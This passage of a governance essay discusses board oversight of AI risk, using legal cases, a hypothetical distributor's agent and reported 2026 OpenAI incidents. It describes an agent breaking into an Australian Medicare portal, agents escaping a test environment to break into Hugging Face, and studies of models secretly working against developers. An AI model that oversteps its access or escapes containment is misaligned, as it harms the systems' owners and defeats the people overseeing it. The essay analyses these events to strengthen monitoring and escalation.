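Delaware's minimum standard comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors. The Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reasonable system for reporting problems to them. Under later decisions, directors may be liable if they utterly failed to set up such a system, or if they set one up and consciously ignored it. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so bad judgement alone is not enough.

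*Marchand v Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders can sometimes get past this barrier. Blue Bell sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, managers had received worrying test results, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell pointed out that it had followed food regulations and that managers regularly told the board about operations. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. It reasoned that food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, so the directors needed their own way of monitoring it.

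The legal standard for directors' oversight is still low. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered a serious cyberattack. The complaint alleged that the responsible committee had not reported to the full board on cybersecurity for 26 months. The judge was critical of the oversight but did not find bad faith. Delaware's courts have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee ordinary business losses. Unwanted garden hoses are such a loss, but ignoring a credit model that unlawfully refused hundreds of shopkeepers would be much more dangerous for directors. Officers such as the finance chief also have a duty of oversight, as the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's.

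In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over AI agents, though not under these rules. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth before safety. Because the state is suing the company, the case will not directly settle what directors owe their shareholders. It may bring out evidence of what the directors knew, which a shareholder could use later.

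Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, the board of a British listed company should declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. It should also describe any that were ineffective and what the company is doing about them. The board decides which controls are material, and these include operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. The provision applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, and a company may depart from it if it explains why.

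If the distributor were listed in London, its gateway would probably be a material control, because the other limits depend on it. If the gateway failed in June but worked on 31 December, the board could still declare it effective at that date. However, under the Code the board should also monitor its controls through the year and explain how it did so, which makes the June failure harder to overlook. The quarterly reports would supply most of the evidence.

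### Testing escalation on the Medicare incident

On 18 June 2026 in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Someone had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. It got into the portal after failing to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

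| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
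| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have heard | 92 |

OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. The incident was therefore less harmful than it might have been, but OpenAI could not have known that before it checked.

OpenAI did not detect the breach for the first 54 days, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that period. It found the breach only because it reviewed old records after a worse incident in July, when its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since improved its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model reached the live internet in September, the new system raised an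 alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face records and found that the system would have alerted staff more than 30 hours before the break-in. That result is less impressive because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for.

Escalation failed over the next 29 days, because OpenAI's staff knew of the breach and the people responsible for the portal did not. The distributor's last trigger requires notice within 72 hours of a suspected break-in. A similar rule at OpenAI would have produced an email by 15 August, 26 days earlier. It might also have required a telephone call, which would have avoided the public inbox.

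Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He accepted that it is better to inform people even with partial information and promised immediate notice in future, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Nine days later another executive, Chris Lehane, described a weaker commitment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation once it is confident it has identified an incident, and that it has not committed to a timetable.

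A promise to act "once confident" lets the company choose when its deadline starts to run. It should run from the first suspicion. This would cause some false alarms, and Lehane has a fair point that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to know at once. The company could send a few lines within 72 hours and a full account once it has one.

#### The board committee's part

OpenAI's committee for this kind of risk is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, told Fortune (2025) that it could ask the company to delay a model's release until it dealt with certain risks, but would not say whether the committee had done so. He later testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that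 campaigns for the nonprofit to keep control. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, an Argentine report based on TechCrunch, describes the committee as having the final say on releases.

That is more power than most risk committees have, and Kolter's testimony is evidence that the committee has used it. But the Medicare breach happened while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model. A committee whose clearest power applies at release can easily learn too late about what happens before release. OpenAI hasn't published the full scope of the committee's authority, so the committee may have had the power to intervene earlier.

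Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know when the committee learned of the Medicare breach. Not For Private Gain, writing before the breach became public, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack. It also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had their own staff. The group criticizes OpenAI but credits the committee with the two delays. OpenAI could answer the questions about what the committee was told and whether it has staff by publishing a few dates and numbers.

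Two OpenAI employees told reporters that, months before the July attack, they had emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages.

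If the account is right, the employees' warning went no further than people who had a deadline. At the distributor, a buyer worried about the agent would normally tell Marsh, who also has reasons to keep it running. Every employee should therefore have the committee chair's address, and the compliance manager should have to tell the chair about any safety warning a manager has rejected. Most of these warnings will be mistaken or trivial, but five a quarter, at 20 minutes each, would take the chair less than two hours.

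Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined OpenAI's committee on 9 September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. His expertise should help the committee ask better questions, but whether it gets prompt answers depends on what OpenAI's managers must report and when.

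### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary, and two of its four layers of control concern the board and outside auditors:

| Layer | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems |
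| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and fix problems |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether they work |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee oversee the controls, and receive reports from the internal team and the external auditor |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) likewise describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee must also make sure the company fixes the problems identified in the reports.

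A committee that hears from the auditor as well as from managers can compare the two accounts, and managers would find it harder to hide a warning from the committee. The distributor could copy this arrangement by having its auditor send findings on the gateway straight to the committee chair, with a copy to the finance chief. The committee should also keep a list of unsolved problems, with a deadline for fixing each one.

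The weak point is the word "independent". Business Standard notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, although the companies will meet to agree on standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds a "giant loophole" here and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the problem is real, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor and defines the auditor's task can get a favourable report without anyone lying.

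The committee's independence can be just as doubtful. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an advocacy website, reports that only two of the 11 directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board, Kolter and Christiano, do not also sit on the for-profit company's board, so the other nine must oversee the safety of models they also want to sell.

OpenAI has since begun to carry out the auditor term. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. ITPro reports that they will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. OpenAI linked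 the assessments to its commitments under the accord.

This is much deeper access than most software auditors receive. But Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find faults in models during training, which is useful but isn't an audit. As ITPro describes the plans, each firm looks at part of the system, and it is unclear who will tell the board committee whether the controls work as a whole. The first reports should make this clearer.

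According to Crowell & Moring, Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles, and California has passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. They add that a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027. The accord also refers to companies "deploying" frontier models, which could describe thousands of businesses. The accord does not bind any of them, and the distributor does not have to act on it.

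### Whether committees only produce paper

Many managers would say that this adds documents and meetings but no control, and a good deal of evidence supports them. The committee at Silicon Valley Bank tolerated breaches of important controls. The American banks that had to set up risk committees did not become measurably safer. The gateway has to stop individual orders, such as one for garden hoses, because a committee that receives a page of numbers every quarter cannot.

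The distributor still needs a risk committee. The finance chief sets the agent's limits, acts on most of the triggers and benefits if purchasing costs fall, so somebody else has to decide how much the company may lose. Without the committee, a finance chief could raise the weekly limit from $250,000 to $1 million in a busy month, and the gateway would then enforce the higher limit.

The complaint is fair for committees that only receive information. The distributor can check whether it has one by listing what changed because of each of the last four reports, such as a lower limit, a stopped system or a refused request for a new agent. Each report takes the compliance manager about a day to prepare and four directors an hour each to read and discuss, or about 48 hours of work a year. If nothing changed in a year, the distributor should shorten the report or change the triggers, unless the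 systems ran without trouble.

Drills are better evidence than meeting minutes that the process works. Once or twice a year, the audit committee could have someone enter a fictitious loss of $16,000 in a test copy of the records and tell the finance chief only that a trigger has gone off. Within four hours, the finance chief should order the agent returned to low limits, and the chair should hear about it within 24 hours. If the chair hasn't heard by then, the company should keep the real agent on low limits until it has found out why and passed a second drill.
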